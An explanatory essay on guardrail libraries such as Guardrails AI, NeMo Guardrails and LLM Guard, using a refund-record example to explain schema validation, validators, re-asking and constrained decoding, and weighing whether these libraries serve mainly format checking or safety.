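# Structured-output validation as the main practical use of guardrail libraries

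## Guardrail libraries, schemas and the claim about their use

A guardrail library is software that developers place around a language model to check, change or block its inputs and outputs. Makers and researchers often present these libraries as safety tools, but they also have a more routine use, making sure that a model's output is in a format that other software can read. People who study AI safety have a reason to care which use is more common, because the spread of guardrail libraries looks like evidence that safety research is reaching ordinary software.

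Take a developer at an online shop who wants a model to read complaints and start refunds. A customer writes that the kettle from order 48213 arrived cracked and that she wants her $34.50 back. The shop's payment program needs an order number, an amount and a reason code. The model replies that it is so sorry to hear about the kettle, that order 48213 certainly seems to qualify, and that $34.50 should be on its way soon. A person would find that a perfectly good answer. The payment program can do nothing with it, because the amount sits somewhere in a sentence whose wording changes every time. What the program can read is this:

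```json
{
  "order_id": "48213",
  "amount": 34.50,
  "reason": "damaged"
}
```

The notation is JSON, plain text that pairs labels with values, and nearly every programming language has a standard tool for reading it. To get the same layout every time, the developer writes a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values that an output must have. Here the schema might require a five-digit order number, an amount between 0 and 500, and one of three reasons ("damaged", "late" or "wrong_item"). Structured output is model output that has to follow a schema. In Python, developers often write the schema as a class with Pydantic, a package for declaring data types. Guardrails AI, the company behind the best-known guardrail library, does this in its introductory example, where the model has to return only a pet's species and name.

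A validator is one check, which passes or fails a piece of text or data. One validator might test whether the reply parses as JSON at all, another whether the amount falls within the range. The guardrail library supplies the validators, runs them at the right moment and lets the developer choose what follows a failure. The program can stop with an error, strip out the offending part, or try re-asking, which means sending the output back to the model with the error message and a request to correct it. (Constrained decoding, a different technique, heads off the failure by letting the model choose only tokens, the word pieces from which it builds text, that keep the output within the schema.)

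Nobody in the kettle story is in danger from the chatty reply. The refund just doesn't go out.

### The libraries

Guardrails AI is both a company and its Python package. The company says the package guards inputs and outputs to detect and reduce particular risks, and also helps generate structured data. The *Introduction* in its current documentation describes a framework that "validates and structures data from language models" through checks that range from simple pattern matching to detecting mentions of competitors.

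NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA that sits between the user and the model and steers the conversation. Developers write their rules, or "rails", in Colang, a small language for describing how a dialogue should go. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) gives these examples of rails: avoiding harmful topics, following a set dialogue path, keeping to a style of language and, last in the list, extracting structured data.

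Protect AI, the security company that developed LLM Guard, describes it on its *LLM Guard* page as a security toolkit that cleans up text, detects harmful language, prevents data leaks and resists prompt injection. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that tries to make the model follow someone other than its developer or user. In *LLM Guard*, a reference page from October 2026, Cankurt counts 15 scanners for inputs and 20 for outputs ("scanner" is Protect AI's word for a validator). The toolkit's GitHub repository went read-only in July 2026, but developers can still install the package.

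Llama Guard often appears in the same lists as guardrail libraries, but it is a classifier, a model whose only task is to sort text into categories. A guardrail library can call it as one check among others. The original *Llama Guard* (2023) adapted a small Llama 2 model to classify both users' prompts and models' replies against a list of safety risks. Llama Guard 4, documented on Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page, has 12 billion parameters and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe" it adds the codes of the categories that the text violates, from a default list of 14 that runs from violent crimes to abuse of code interpreters. NeMo Guardrails can pass both inputs and outputs to Llama Guard, and NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard Integration* guide shows the result as a yes or no on whether to allow the message, plus the list of violations. Guardrails AI wraps an older version as a single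 validator. Even here the calling program depends on a set format, and a free-form paragraph about the message would be of little use to it.

### Three kinds of check

Guardrails AI publishes its validators as separate packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software, each with a one-line description. Two of the simplest format checks would each have caught the kettle reply: `valid-json`, which tests whether text parses as JSON, and `valid-choices`, which tests whether a value comes from a given list.

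Passing format and range checks proves little about whether the content is correct. Suppose the model returns an amount of $43.50 instead of $34.50. The JSON parses and the amount is in range, but the shop overpays by $9. Catching this error requires a quality check, which tests whether an output serves its task. The `qa-relevance-llm-eval` validator sends the model a second request to judge whether its first response was relevant to the prompt. The `provenance-nli` validator compares generated text with a source and removes anything the source does not support.

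A harm check tests for output that could harm people or systems. The `toxic-language` validator flags abusive text, and `detect-pii` looks for personally identifiable information, such as another customer's home address in a refund's reason field.

Published accounts of guardrails tend to mix these kinds. In *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), Dong, Mu and colleagues define a guardrail as an algorithm that looks at a model's inputs or outputs and decides whether and how to act to reduce their risks. They then describe Guardrails AI as a way to add "structure, type and quality guarantees" to outputs, with toxicity checks that developers can add through additional classifier models. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) groups Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails as "programmable safety frameworks", then describes Guardrails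 AI by its schemas and its constraints on type and factuality. On that usage, a rule that a refund amount must be a number is a safety measure. The packages themselves also mix the kinds. Protect AI's *JSON Scanner* page documents a component of LLM Guard that finds JSON in a model's output, tests it and repairs it if possible. Because the scanner belongs to a security toolkit, it returns a risk score along with the repaired JSON.

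Any count of checks needs a rule for sorting them, and the later evidence relies on the maker's published description of each check. A check is a harm check if its description mentions harm to people or systems (abusive or dangerous content, exposed personal data or secrets, or an attack), whatever technique it uses. Otherwise, it is a format check if it covers only form, meaning syntax, type, length, pattern, or a permitted range or list. All other checks are quality checks. Requiring an output to match a schema counts as a format check even if the developer adds no named validator.

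Two borderline cases show how the rule works. The `exclude-sql-predicates` validator looks for particular terms in a query written in SQL, the standard language for databases. A developer might ban DROP, for instance, which can delete a whole table. The test is syntactic, but it counts as a harm check because Guardrails AI says its purpose is to prevent SQL injection attacks, in which an attacker inserts commands into a query. The `valid-sql` validator checks only whether a query's syntax is correct, so it counts as a format check.

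The other case is `restrict-to-topic`, which passes a text only if it keeps to subjects the developer has allowed and avoids those the developer has ruled out. Its description mentions no harm, and topic is not a matter of form, so this is a quality check. There is a fair argument for calling it a harm check instead. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog*, introduced as covering common safety and security concerns, lists topic control beside content safety and jailbreak protection (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training). Llama Guard's default hazards also include specialised financial, medical or legal advice, which would be off topic for a shop's refund assistant. But the same assistant would also be off topic if it discussed recipes, which would embarrass the shop without injuring anyone, and a description that mentions only topics doesn't distinguish harmful digressions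 from harmless ones. Moving topic checks into the harm column would lengthen that column but leave the format column unchanged.

Fact-checking raises the same problem on a larger scale. Under the rule, both fact-checking and hallucination detection count as quality checks, because they test whether an answer agrees with a source or whether several answers from the same model agree with each other. But Rebedea and colleagues list both among their rails "for LLM safety", next to moderation, and a confident falsehood about a drug dose can hurt someone.

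The rule misclassifies some uses in both directions. `regex-match` tests text against any pattern the developer supplies, and its description mentions email addresses and phone numbers, so the rule counts it as format even when a developer uses it to catch leaked card numbers. This error favours the view that guardrails are mostly about form. Guardrails AI describes `toxic-language` as keeping communications "professional and appropriate", but the rule counts it as harm even when a company installs it purely to protect its tone of voice, which is an error against that view.

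### Four claims in one

The view that structured output is the main practical use of these libraries circulates mostly as a remark. neuzhou's *Guardrails AI*, a short analysis of the package's code on a personal site, has a crisp version: "Closer to a package manager with a validation engine than a security tool." That is a judgement about how one package works, and people who repeat the idea usually mean a good deal more by it. It breaks into four claims:

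1. Guardrails AI began as a tool for validating output.
2. Developers need structure from a model more often than they need harm prevented.
3. Most use of guardrail libraries is format checking.
4. Counts of guardrail adoption therefore overstate the transfer of safety research, that is, the passage of its findings and methods into software that developers run.

The main use of guardrail libraries can't be inferred from their original purpose or from developers' need for structured output. A package can begin as a format tool and later gain users who want something else from it. Developers may also need structure every day without ever installing a guardrail library, because Pydantic alone can test a record against a schema and many models can fill in a set layout through function calling, a built-in way of returning arguments for a program to use. If so, the people who do install a guardrail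 library could be those worried about harm, and its use could be mostly harm-related even though the need for structure is widespread.

The claim about use is also the one most likely to be true of one library and false of another. Some examples suggest that it holds for Guardrails AI. LlamaIndex, a framework for building applications on language models, connected to the package through an output parser, a class described in its code as meant to "parse, validate, and correct errors programmatically". *Validating Outputs*, a tutorial from the model company Cohere, has the reader define an output schema and download two validators, one for numerical ranges and one for lists of choices. Both are format checks. The one available description of how LLM Guard is typically used suggests the opposite. In *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a 2026 post for the vendor Grepture, Ben writes that most teams ran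 a small core of scanners for personal data, secrets, prompt injection and sometimes toxicity. He places JSON validation among the many other scanners that teams either left unused or could replace with a few lines of code. He gives no data, and Grepture sells a replacement for those core scanners. But one would expect this pattern of use for a package that its maker sold as security from the start. A figure for "guardrail libraries" as a group will therefore depend heavily on which libraries are included.

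The weaker claim that most use of guardrail libraries is meant to make an application work, rather than to prevent harm, may hold up better. If format checks make up 40% of use and quality checks another 35%, this claim is true even though most use is not format checking. The conclusion about transfer needs only the weaker claim, along with an account of where each check came from. Counting checks can't provide that account, because a harm check such as a list of banned words can be written without drawing on safety research.

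Each kind of evidence bears on only some of these claims. Makers' own statements can settle how Guardrails AI began, but they show what a company wanted buyers to think rather than what buyers did. Package contents show what is on offer. Downloads are a closer measure of use, and a better one for Guardrails AI since August 2026, when it retired its private registry and made each validator an ordinary public package. However, an automated build that reinstalls a package every night inflates the count, and people who use only schema enforcement never download a validator, because that feature is in the core package. Public source code shows which checks developers called and with what settings, but it includes many tutorials and experiments and excludes private systems such as a bank's customer service software. Surveys and interviews are the best evidence of what developers need, though the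 results depend on who answered and how the question defined a guardrail. Experiments can establish whether enforcing a schema makes output more reliable or safer, but not how many people enforce one. The claim about transfer depends on all of this evidence and on a decision about what counts as safety research.

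## How a guardrail library checks and repairs an output

Suppose the shop's developer puts Guardrails AI between the model and the payment program. The refund record from the kettle story can contain little that is harmful, since its fields accept only five digits, a number and a word from a short list. But the developer then adds a fourth field for a one-sentence apology to send the customer with the refund. This field accepts any text the model writes, so it could contain an insult or another customer's address.

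### Describing the record

The developer writes the record as a Pydantic class and attaches validators to its fields (import lines left out):

```python
class Refund(BaseModel):
    order_id: str = Field(
        validators=[RegexMatch(regex=r"^\d{5}$", on_fail="reask")])
    amount: float = Field(
        validators=[ValidRange(min=0, max=500, on_fail="reask")])
    reason: Literal["damaged", "late", "wrong_item"]
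    note: str = Field(
        description="one-sentence message to the customer",
        validators=[DetectPII(pii_entities="pii", on_fail="fix"),
                    ToxicLanguage(on_fail="exception")])

guard = Guard.for_pydantic(Refund)
```

The layout copies the example in Guardrails AI's *Generate structured data*, a courier's delivery schedule with a pattern check on each customer's name. Each validator's `on_fail` setting determines what happens when its check fails. The last line creates a guard, the object that calls the model, runs the checks and keeps a history of the calls.

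The developer could write the same schema in RAIL, short for "Reliable AI markup Language", a dialect of XML that Guardrails AI designed for the purpose. A RAIL line for the amount, with only the lower limit, looks like this:

```xml
<float name="amount" format="min-val: 0" on-fail-min-val="reask"/>
```

The tag gives the type, `format` holds the check, and the `on-fail` attribute names the failure action. Guardrails AI's *Use Guardrails via RAIL* compares these attributes to the styling and event handlers of a web page. It also notes that if the developer mistypes `float` as `flaot`, the library treats the field as ordinary text and runs no quality checks on it. The library raises an error only if the developer has turned on strict mode.

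The model also needs to receive the schema. For a RAIL file, the library compiles the output section into XML for the prompt, leaving out the `on-fail` attributes, which specify what to do when a check fails. A ready-made prompt ending tells the model to "ONLY return a valid JSON object (no other text is necessary)" and to use `null` wherever it is unsure. With a Pydantic class, the developer places a template variable in the prompt, and the library replaces it with the schema and similar instructions.

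Older versions sometimes inserted this text automatically. According to Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.6.0*, the company stopped doing this because developers found it confusing to have their prompts changed without being asked. If a developer now forgets the variable, the guard tests replies against a layout the model never received, and most of them will fail.

Besides putting the schema in the prompt, the developer can pass it through function calling, or combine the prompt text with JSON mode, a provider setting that ensures valid JSON but no particular fields. Strict JSON mode sends the schema itself to the provider. For open models from the Hugging Face library, the guard can use the jsonformer package for constrained decoding. A developer who prefers to call the model directly can pass the finished reply to the guard's `parse` method, as Guardrails AI's *The Guard* shows. The guard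 then only checks the reply, unless the developer also gives it a model to re-ask.

### One pass through the loop

Around version 0.5, Guardrails AI described the loop as four steps: call the model, parse the reply, validate it, and re-ask if necessary.

Parsing alone repairs many errors. For example, a model might open with "Of course! Here is the record:", put the JSON in a code block, write the amount as the text "34.50" instead of a number, and add a field called `mood`. The library extracts the JSON from the surrounding text, removes fields the schema doesn't list, and converts values to the required type where it can. The payment program gets a clean record without the shop paying for a second request.

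Validation has two stages. The library first compares the whole record with the schema and stops if a field is missing or has the wrong type. If the structure is right, validators then check each field, starting with the innermost ones if the record is nested. Checking structure first saves money because some validators run a machine-learning model, while others only compare numbers, as in a range test. Guardrails AI used to host models for some validators, but its *Migrating to 0.11.0* set August 6, 2026 as the shutdown date for those servers. A company that wants the personal-data check now has to run the model on its own machines or set up its own endpoint.

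Because the guard checks structure first, a reply with broken structure never reaches the harm checks, but the guard still returns the model's unaltered text in a field called `raw_llm_output`. A developer who displays that text as a fallback is showing customers output that has not been checked for harm.

### Failure actions

Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* explains the `on_fail` settings using a toy validator that bans two rude words and the model output "damn you!" The table applies these settings to the refund's note field.

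| Setting | What the guard does | What becomes of "damn you!" |
|---|---|---|
| `reask` | Sends the error message to the model and asks for a new answer | The model writes another note |
| `fix` | Uses the validator's own correction | "you!" |
| `filter` | Drops the failed field and keeps the rest | The record has no note |
| `refrain` | Returns nothing | The whole record is gone |
| `exception` | Raises an error for the program to handle | The run stops |
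| `noop` | Logs the failure and carries on | "damn you!" |
| `fix_reask` | Applies the correction, checks again, re-asks if the check still fails | "you!" |

A developer can also supply a function that handles the failure differently, such as by sending the case to a staff member. The guard logs the failure whichever action it takes.

A fix can make an output valid but leave it wrong. If the model writes 3450 for the amount, a fix that moves the number to the nearest permitted value would refund $500 for a $34.50 kettle. That's why the class above re-asks on the amount. Replacing a leaked name with a placeholder is a safer use of the same setting, because it doesn't require guessing what the model should have written.

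Before version 0.6, Guardrails AI used `noop` for any validator with no `on_fail` setting, so a toxicity check would log an insult and still pass it on to the customer. Guardrails AI changed the default to `exception` because new users couldn't tell whether their validators were working. *Use on_fail actions* still lists `noop` as the default, but the migration guide explicitly announces and explains the change, so `exception` is probably the default in current versions.

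Validators on the same field can call for different actions. When they run concurrently, an exception takes precedence, followed by filtering or refraining, then re-asking, then fixing. If a note contains both an address and an insult, the shop's program therefore gets an error, even though the other validator had corrected the text.

Most of these repairs suit records better than conversation. The `filter` action applies only to structured data. A chat assistant usually streams its answer, showing the words as the model produces them, and Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* lists only `noop` and `exception` as compatible with streaming, although the 0.6 migration guide mentions fixes for some streamed output. For more complicated applications, the company recommends exceptions over re-asks and fixes because the developer's code can then handle each kind of failure differently.

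### Three bad refunds

Now let the model produce three replies to the kettle complaint, each bad in a different way.

In one reply the model leaves off the closing brace:

```text
{"order_id": "48213", "amount": 34.50, "reason": "damaged",
 "note": "Sorry about the kettle."
```

Every value is correct, but the text doesn't parse as JSON. The guard sends the model a request for a new answer, of a type that Guardrails AI uses only for unparseable text. Two other request types cover JSON that doesn't match the schema and a single failed field. No validator has run on the amount or the note yet.

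Another reply loses the decimal point:

```json
{
  "order_id": "48213",
  "amount": 3450,
  "reason": "damaged",
  "note": "Sorry about the kettle."
}
```

This is valid JSON, and 3450 is a number, so the record passes the schema check, but it fails the range validator. The guard then re-asks with a message about the amount. Because the schema came from a Pydantic class, the model by default has to write the whole record again. Guardrails AI's *Guards* documents a setting, `full_schema_reask`, that limits the request to the incorrect values. Rewriting the whole record could introduce an error in the order number, although the new record goes through the same checks.

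The last reply has the right order and amount, with the note "Sorry! The same driver also broke Dana Whitlock's parcel at 12 Elm Road." It passes the parsing, schema and range checks but fails the personal-data check. That check's fix replaces the personal data it recognised with placeholders. If the note had been "Try not to be such an idiot next time", the toxicity check would have raised an error, and the program would have had to handle it before the refund could proceed.

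The personal-data check has no information about who will read the note. In Guardrails AI's demonstration, it flags text in which a man introduces himself by name and gives his own email address. The shop's note would probably also fail if it opened with the customer's name, and she would get an apology with a placeholder where her name should be.

All three replies go through the same loop. The reply with the missing brace leaves it earlier than the others, but in every case the developer makes one call to one guard. A format check and a harm check differ in which validator the developer lists for a field. Someone reading a program's source code therefore has to look at a guard's validators and their settings to learn what the guard is for.

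Software that isn't built for safety uses the same loop. Instructor, a Python library for getting structured data out of models, validates a reply against a Pydantic class and retries with the error message if validation fails. Its example rejects a negative age and allows up to three retries. A developer could put a function that rejects insults in the same place as the age check.

### The arithmetic of re-asking

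Re-asking works very well when failures are random. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of failing, independent of earlier attempts. Out of 1,000 complaints, 100 fail at the first attempt, 10 still fail after one re-ask, and 1 after two. The shop makes 1,000 + 100 + 10 = 1,110 requests, or 1.11 per complaint, and cuts its failure rate from 10% to 0.1%. With a failure rate *p* and up to *r* re-asks, the share still failing is *p*<sup>*r*+1</sup>, and the average number of calls is 1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*<sup>*r*</sup>. A guard that calls the model allows one re-ask by default, which would leave 1% failing in this example.

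Real failures tend to cluster, however. Some customers forget to give an order number, and others want a refund on a $620 espresso machine, which is over the $500 limit. Suppose that half of the original failures come from inputs like these, so that 50 of the 1,000 complaints fail every time. The other 950 produce 50 accidental failures at the first attempt, a rate of about 5.3%, and two re-asks fix nearly all of those. About 5% of all complaints still fail, fifty times the figure from the simple calculation, and the average rises to about 1.15 calls per complaint. Ten re-asks would leave the same 5% failing and raise the average to about 1.55 calls.

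When the re-asks run out, the guard returns a result marked as having failed validation. Guardrails AI warns that the `validated_output` field may then be invalid, so a program that reads it without checking the marker can act on a failed record.

Re-asking could also make the results worse if outputs that the model can't correctly repair start to pass. When told that a missing order number must have five digits, the model can invent one. The correct amount for the espresso machine fails the $500 limit, so only a wrong amount can pass. In both cases, the failure rate falls while the records become less accurate. Allowing `null` for a missing order number and sending expensive items to a human would help more than another re-ask.

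The sums also hold only if the check catches every failure. Retries can remove almost all broken JSON because a parser detects every case, but they can't remove insults that a toxicity classifier misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes are insulting and the classifier catches 80. The other 20 go to customers, because the developer re-asks only when the classifier flags a note. If the 80 replacement notes are insulting at the same 10% rate, about 8 of them will be insulting, and the classifier will miss one or two of those.

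### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding, unlike re-asking, acts while the model is still generating its output. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. With constrained decoding, before picking a token, the software works out which tokens could come next in a valid output and sets the probability of all the others to zero, which engineers call masking.

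Imagine that the model has written `"amount":` and that only four tokens have any real chance of coming next. The numbers are invented.

| Next token | Probability before | Can it start a number? | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `34` | 0.50 | Yes | 0.83 |
| `"$` | 0.30 | No | 0 |
| `43` | 0.10 | Yes | 0.17 |
| `about` | 0.10 | No | 0 |

The mask removes the quotation mark, which would have started a piece of text, and "about", which would have started a conversational sentence. The two remaining probabilities add up to 0.60, so the software divides each by 0.60 to make them sum to one. The amount is now certain to be a number, but the chance that it is 43 instead of the correct 34 has risen from 10% to 17%, because both numbers are equally valid.

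The permitted tokens change with every step, so the software needs a compact way to track them. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes converting the developer's schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to themselves. After each token, the system uses the grammar to determine which tokens may follow and masks the rest. Some other tools use finite-state machines, which are simpler but generally can't keep track of brackets nested to any depth. Either would work for a flat refund record. According to OpenAI, compiling the grammar typically takes under ten seconds and at most about a minute, but happens only on the first request with a new schema.

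OpenAI had also trained the model to follow complicated schemas but decided that training alone wasn't reliable enough for developers. It credits several open-source projects as inspiration, including Instructor and jsonformer, the package that Guardrails AI uses for open models.

Anthropic offers the same kind of feature, but the two companies enforce different parts of a schema. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* lists minimum and maximum values among the supported constraints, except for fine-tuned models. An OpenAI schema can therefore rule out the $3,450 refund in advance, but it can't prevent every error. If a mask stops the model after 345 because another digit would break the $500 limit, the result is a valid but wrong refund of $345.

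Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guarantees an answer's format during generation but doesn't enforce numerical limits at that stage. The company's software development kit (SDK) removes each limit from the schema and mentions it in the field's description instead. The SDK's helpers that validate replies then check the finished answer against the original limit, much as a guardrail library would. A developer who sends the limit without using the SDK gets an error.

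Neither service guarantees that the values are true or that the text is harmless. OpenAI warns that when the input is unrelated to the schema, the model may make up values to fit it. For example, a customer who writes only to praise the kettle could be given a refund. The grammar also allows any string in the note, including an insult such as "Try not to be such an idiot next time."

Even the format can fail in a few situations. If the model refuses a request on safety grounds, the refusal takes priority over the schema. OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic marks the reply as a refusal but still sends the status code for a successful request, so a payment program that checks only the status code will try to parse the refusal as a refund. A reply that reaches its token limit stops, perhaps after `"amount": 3`, and the fragment doesn't parse. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee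 the capitalization of values from a fixed list. The problem typically affects words after a space, so the shop's `wrong_item` is probably safe, but a reason code spelled "wrong item" might come back as "wrong Item" and fail an exact comparison.

The shop can use both layers, because Guardrails AI can pass its schema to a provider's strict mode and then run its validators on the response. The library then has fewer format errors to catch, but it still has to handle refusals and cut-off replies. The range check also remains useful on Claude models, and the checks on the note are just as necessary as before on either service.

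## What the makers said they were building

Shreya Rajpal started Guardrails AI because she couldn't get language models to follow instructions. In late 2022 she was building small applications, including a chatbot for questions about private documents, that worked well much of the time and failed the rest. In a May 2023 Latent Space podcast interview, *Guaranteed quality and structure in LLM outputs*, she said she was "solving for my own pain points". She explained that developers could control the model only through the prompt, and that adding capital letters and exclamation marks had limited effect.

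An account like this is good evidence of what a founder meant to build, but such accounts become less reliable once the founder has investors and customers to please, so the date of each one matters.

### A credit card agreement

While writing the package, Rajpal tested it on her own Chase credit card agreement. She told Labenz in *Keeping the AI Revolution on the Rails with Shreya Rajpal*, another interview from that spring, that she wanted the agreement's main terms as JSON. An interest rate had to be a number in a plausible range, and a fee needed a name short enough to display. As with the kettle refund, other software was going to read the result.

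The idea came partly from her years in self-driving cars, where a machine-learning model recognises objects and passes its results to a rule-based system that decides how to drive. Something between the two has to handle the model's mistakes. Her two biggest inspirations for the package itself were Pydantic and the event handlers of web pages. A web page's author attaches an event handler to a button so that code runs when someone clicks it, much as a developer attaches an `on_fail` action to a field.

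Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the public Guardrails AI repository to January 29, 2023. In its alpha-stage README (the repository's front page), Guardrails AI offered to add "structure, type and quality guarantees" to a model's output. Its examples of quality were text free of bias and code free of bugs.

By May the package had about 20 validators, and the Latent Space hosts asked which ones were surprisingly popular. Rajpal answered that the obvious favourites were those that guaranteed structure and type. She called this the "core proposition" of the package and the first problem people tried to solve. Unlike most of the makers' statements, her answer describes how people used the package, and she had talked to a lot of users by then. But she gave no figures, and the project was three and a half months old.

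She was more excited about a new check on database queries. It builds a sandbox from the developer's database schema, runs the model's query there and sends any error back to the model for correction. She had released it two days earlier, and people were already swapping it into their products.

The library also had harm checks early on, and a profanity check was the first validator one of the hosts read out. Rajpal didn't treat it as special. She had talked to someone building a tool for content creators, who found that the models' polite defaults made the text less authentic, and she was happy for a developer to write a validator that required some profanity. Labenz asked how her package compared with OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which flags text in a fixed set of harmful categories. She thought the service was great but narrow. Moderation was one of many validators in her library, and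 the same pattern could catch code that didn't run or a summary that didn't match its source.

Labenz proposed security as a reason to use the package, and Rajpal agreed that prompt injection was a big operational risk, best handled with checks on both the model's inputs and its outputs. In the Latent Space interview, Rajpal raised prompt injection herself, but her example was a company's chatbot that might have been discussing competitors for months without the owner knowing.

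On this evidence, Guardrails AI began as a tool for validating output. Its first use, and apparently its most popular, was extracting records. Within a few months it also checked summaries and queries and tested for bad language, so it would be too narrow to call it a format checker that acquired other checks later. In Rajpal's account, all of these uses were meant to get the output the developer wanted.

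### From structure to risk

The word "safety" became more prominent that autumn. A September 18 interview appeared as TWIML AI's *Ensuring LLM Safety for Production Applications with Shreya Rajpal* (2023). The podcast presumably chose the title, and the episode summary is mostly about hallucination and validators that enforce correctness and reliability. But Rajpal (2023) also called the package a "safety firewall" around language models in *Trust, but Verify*, a talk to software engineers.

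Rajpal's firewall had to keep attackers out, as an ordinary firewall does, and also stop a McDonald's chatbot from recommending Burger King. She opened with the problem of an application that works when its developer tests it but fails as soon as somebody else tries it, and she listed hallucination, incorrect structure and prompt injection together as causes. Later she walked through the example of a chatbot that answers questions from a company's help pages, where a correct response had no invented facts, no swearing and no mention of competitors. Under the rule for sorting checks, that definition covers both harm checks and quality checks.

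The company began using more terms for its product when it announced $7.5 million in seed funding on February 15, 2024, alongside the launch of Guardrails Hub, its public catalogue of validators. The press release, carried by TMCnet as *Guardrails AI is Solving the LLM Reliability Problem for AI Developers* (2024), introduces an "AI assurance company" and describes its product as a "reliability layer" in one paragraph and a "safety layer" in another. An industry analyst quoted in the release uses the term "governance layer". The release gives three examples of what a model must not do, with consequences ranging from possible injury to a lost sale: give medical advice on behalf of a health insurer, cite invented cases in a lawyer's name, or recommend a competitor to a customer.

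The only customer statement comes from Shrey Shahi, an adviser to the chief executive of the trading company Robinhood, in the same release. The release introduces his statement as describing the critical role of "AI safety with Guardrails", but Shahi talks about Robinhood's "safety first value" and its wish to adopt AI responsibly. He mentions no particular check, so the quotation can't show whether Robinhood was blocking harmful text or validating JSON.

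In the launch post, Guardrails AI's *The Future of AI Reliability Is Open and Collaborative* (2024), Rajpal writes mainly about reliability and trust. But Rajpal also promises to "supercharge your safety", with code that combines a toxicity check and a check for the names of Apple and Samsung.

The alpha README had started with structure, but by February 2025 Guardrails AI's README listed detecting and reducing "specific types of risks" first and generating structured data second. The company had also just launched the Guardrails Index, a benchmark that compared the accuracy and speed of 24 guardrails in six categories. Joint work with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails followed in September 2025.

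The first worked example that the company put before developers changed less than its description of the product:

| Text | Description of the product | First worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI, alpha README | "structure, type and quality guarantees" | A paragraph about bank runs must have 200 to 280 characters |
| Rajpal, talk, 2023 | "safety firewall" | Help pages must support an answer about changing a password |
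| Guardrails AI, Hub launch post, February 2024 | "reliability, correctness, and alignment" | A name must start with a capital letter |
| Guardrails AI, README, February 2025 | Reducing "specific types of risks" | A phone number must match a pattern |

Three of these are format checks, the password answer is a quality check, and none is a harm check. The 2025 README defines validators as measures of risk, but its example tests whether a text is exactly two words long. This is weak evidence of the makers' priorities, since a pattern check is the easiest kind to demonstrate. It needs no machine-learning model, and the reader can easily see why the bad input failed. Still, a developer who followed any of the written guides in order would have enforced a format before blocking an insult.

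Risk may have moved to the front because model providers were taking over the other half of the product. Labenz, whose company Waymark generates video scripts, said in 2023 that GPT-4 already kept to his format quite reliably. Rajpal's package appealed to him because it might let him use a model that cost a twentieth as much. Rajpal told Latent Space that OpenAI's models had started to produce mostly valid web addresses, and she guessed that the company had added internal checks. She was betting that models would stay unpredictable however large they grew, and that different applications would always need different checks. In 2024 OpenAI began to enforce developers' schemas during generation, which gave a company selling guardrails good reason to talk about the checks that didn't come with the model. This explanation of the company's motive is a guess, and large customers with compliance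 departments could also have pushed it in the same direction.

### The sale to Harvey

Harvey, which sells AI to law firms and corporate legal departments, announced on September 9, 2026 that it had bought Guardrails AI. Harvey (2026) calls Guardrails AI "an AI security platform for agents" (agents are models that carry out a task over many steps) and a pioneer of "AI reliability and simulation infrastructure". Its explanation of the purchase is entirely about reliability, because Harvey's agents now spend hours or days on a piece of legal work and nobody wants to discover errors after the client has received it.

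The announcement emphasizes Snowglobe, a simulator that uses artificial users to test an agent before release, whereas a guardrail library checks each output as the application runs. Rajpal's explanation of why she started the company had hardly changed in three years. She said the hard part was knowing how a system behaves "on the inputs nobody thought to test", which is the 2023 complaint about applications that work only for their own developers. The announcement never mentions schemas or, despite the word "security", attackers.

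The Next Web's *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* also calls Guardrails AI an agent security startup, and describes its business as tools for testing how agents behave. The companies didn't disclose the price of the acquisition. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, said the company looks for strong teams more than particular products and treats such deals as acquihires, purchases made mainly to hire the staff.

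The open-source library's future is therefore uncertain. Harvey praises it but doesn't promise to maintain it, and The Next Web doesn't mention its future. Rajpal, her co-founder Zayd Simjee and their team went straight to work on Harvey's own AI projects. But the library's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone continue developing the code, and since August 2026 developers have been able to install and run its validators without the company's servers. In late October Cankurt was still recommending Guardrails AI as a maintained alternative to LLM Guard, although his page doesn't mention the sale.

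LLM Guard is a discouraging precedent. Protect AI bought its developer, Laiyer AI, in January 2024 and planned a commercial version. Palo Alto Networks later bought Protect AI, and Ben says development slowed through 2025. The last release came out in May 2025, and the repository closed to changes on July 9, 2026. Protect AI wanted the product, so if Harvey mainly wanted the people, it has less reason than Protect AI did to spend time on the library it now owns.

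### Two libraries with other beginnings

NVIDIA's researchers began NeMo Guardrails with the problem of keeping a chatbot off harmful topics and on a set conversational path. At the kettle shop, a developer might use the toolkit to write a path for complaints, in which the assistant asks for the order number, confirms what broke and offers a refund, and a rule for customers who want to argue about an election. These controls serve both safety and customer service, and none of them requires the assistant to produce JSON.

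LLM Guard was built for security. Ecosyste.ms dates its repository to July 27, 2023, six months after Guardrails AI's. Help Net Security reported that companies were hesitant to adopt language models because of the security risks and lack of control. Oleksandr Yaremchuk, one of LLM Guard's creators, told the outlet he wanted to build "the market's preferred open-source security toolkit". The kettle customer, for example, might paste her card number into the complaint. As Cankurt describes it, LLM Guard's Anonymize scanner replaces the number with a placeholder before the text goes to the model, and a matching scanner can restore it in the reply when that is safe. A schema for the model's output would not protect it, because the number is in the input.

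Of the three libraries, only Guardrails AI fits the story of a format tool that people later mistook for a safety tool. LLM Guard has a JSON scanner and NeMo Guardrails can extract structured data, but their makers added these features to packages with other aims. If the origin of Guardrails AI is evidence that guardrail libraries are for structure, the origin of LLM Guard is equally good evidence that they are for security.

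The Guardrails AI story could carry more weight if that library had many times more users than the other two combined, because its typical use would then dominate any total. But those users would also have to resemble the people Rajpal was talking to in May 2023, and many of them arrived after the README put risk first and after model providers had begun to enforce schemas themselves.

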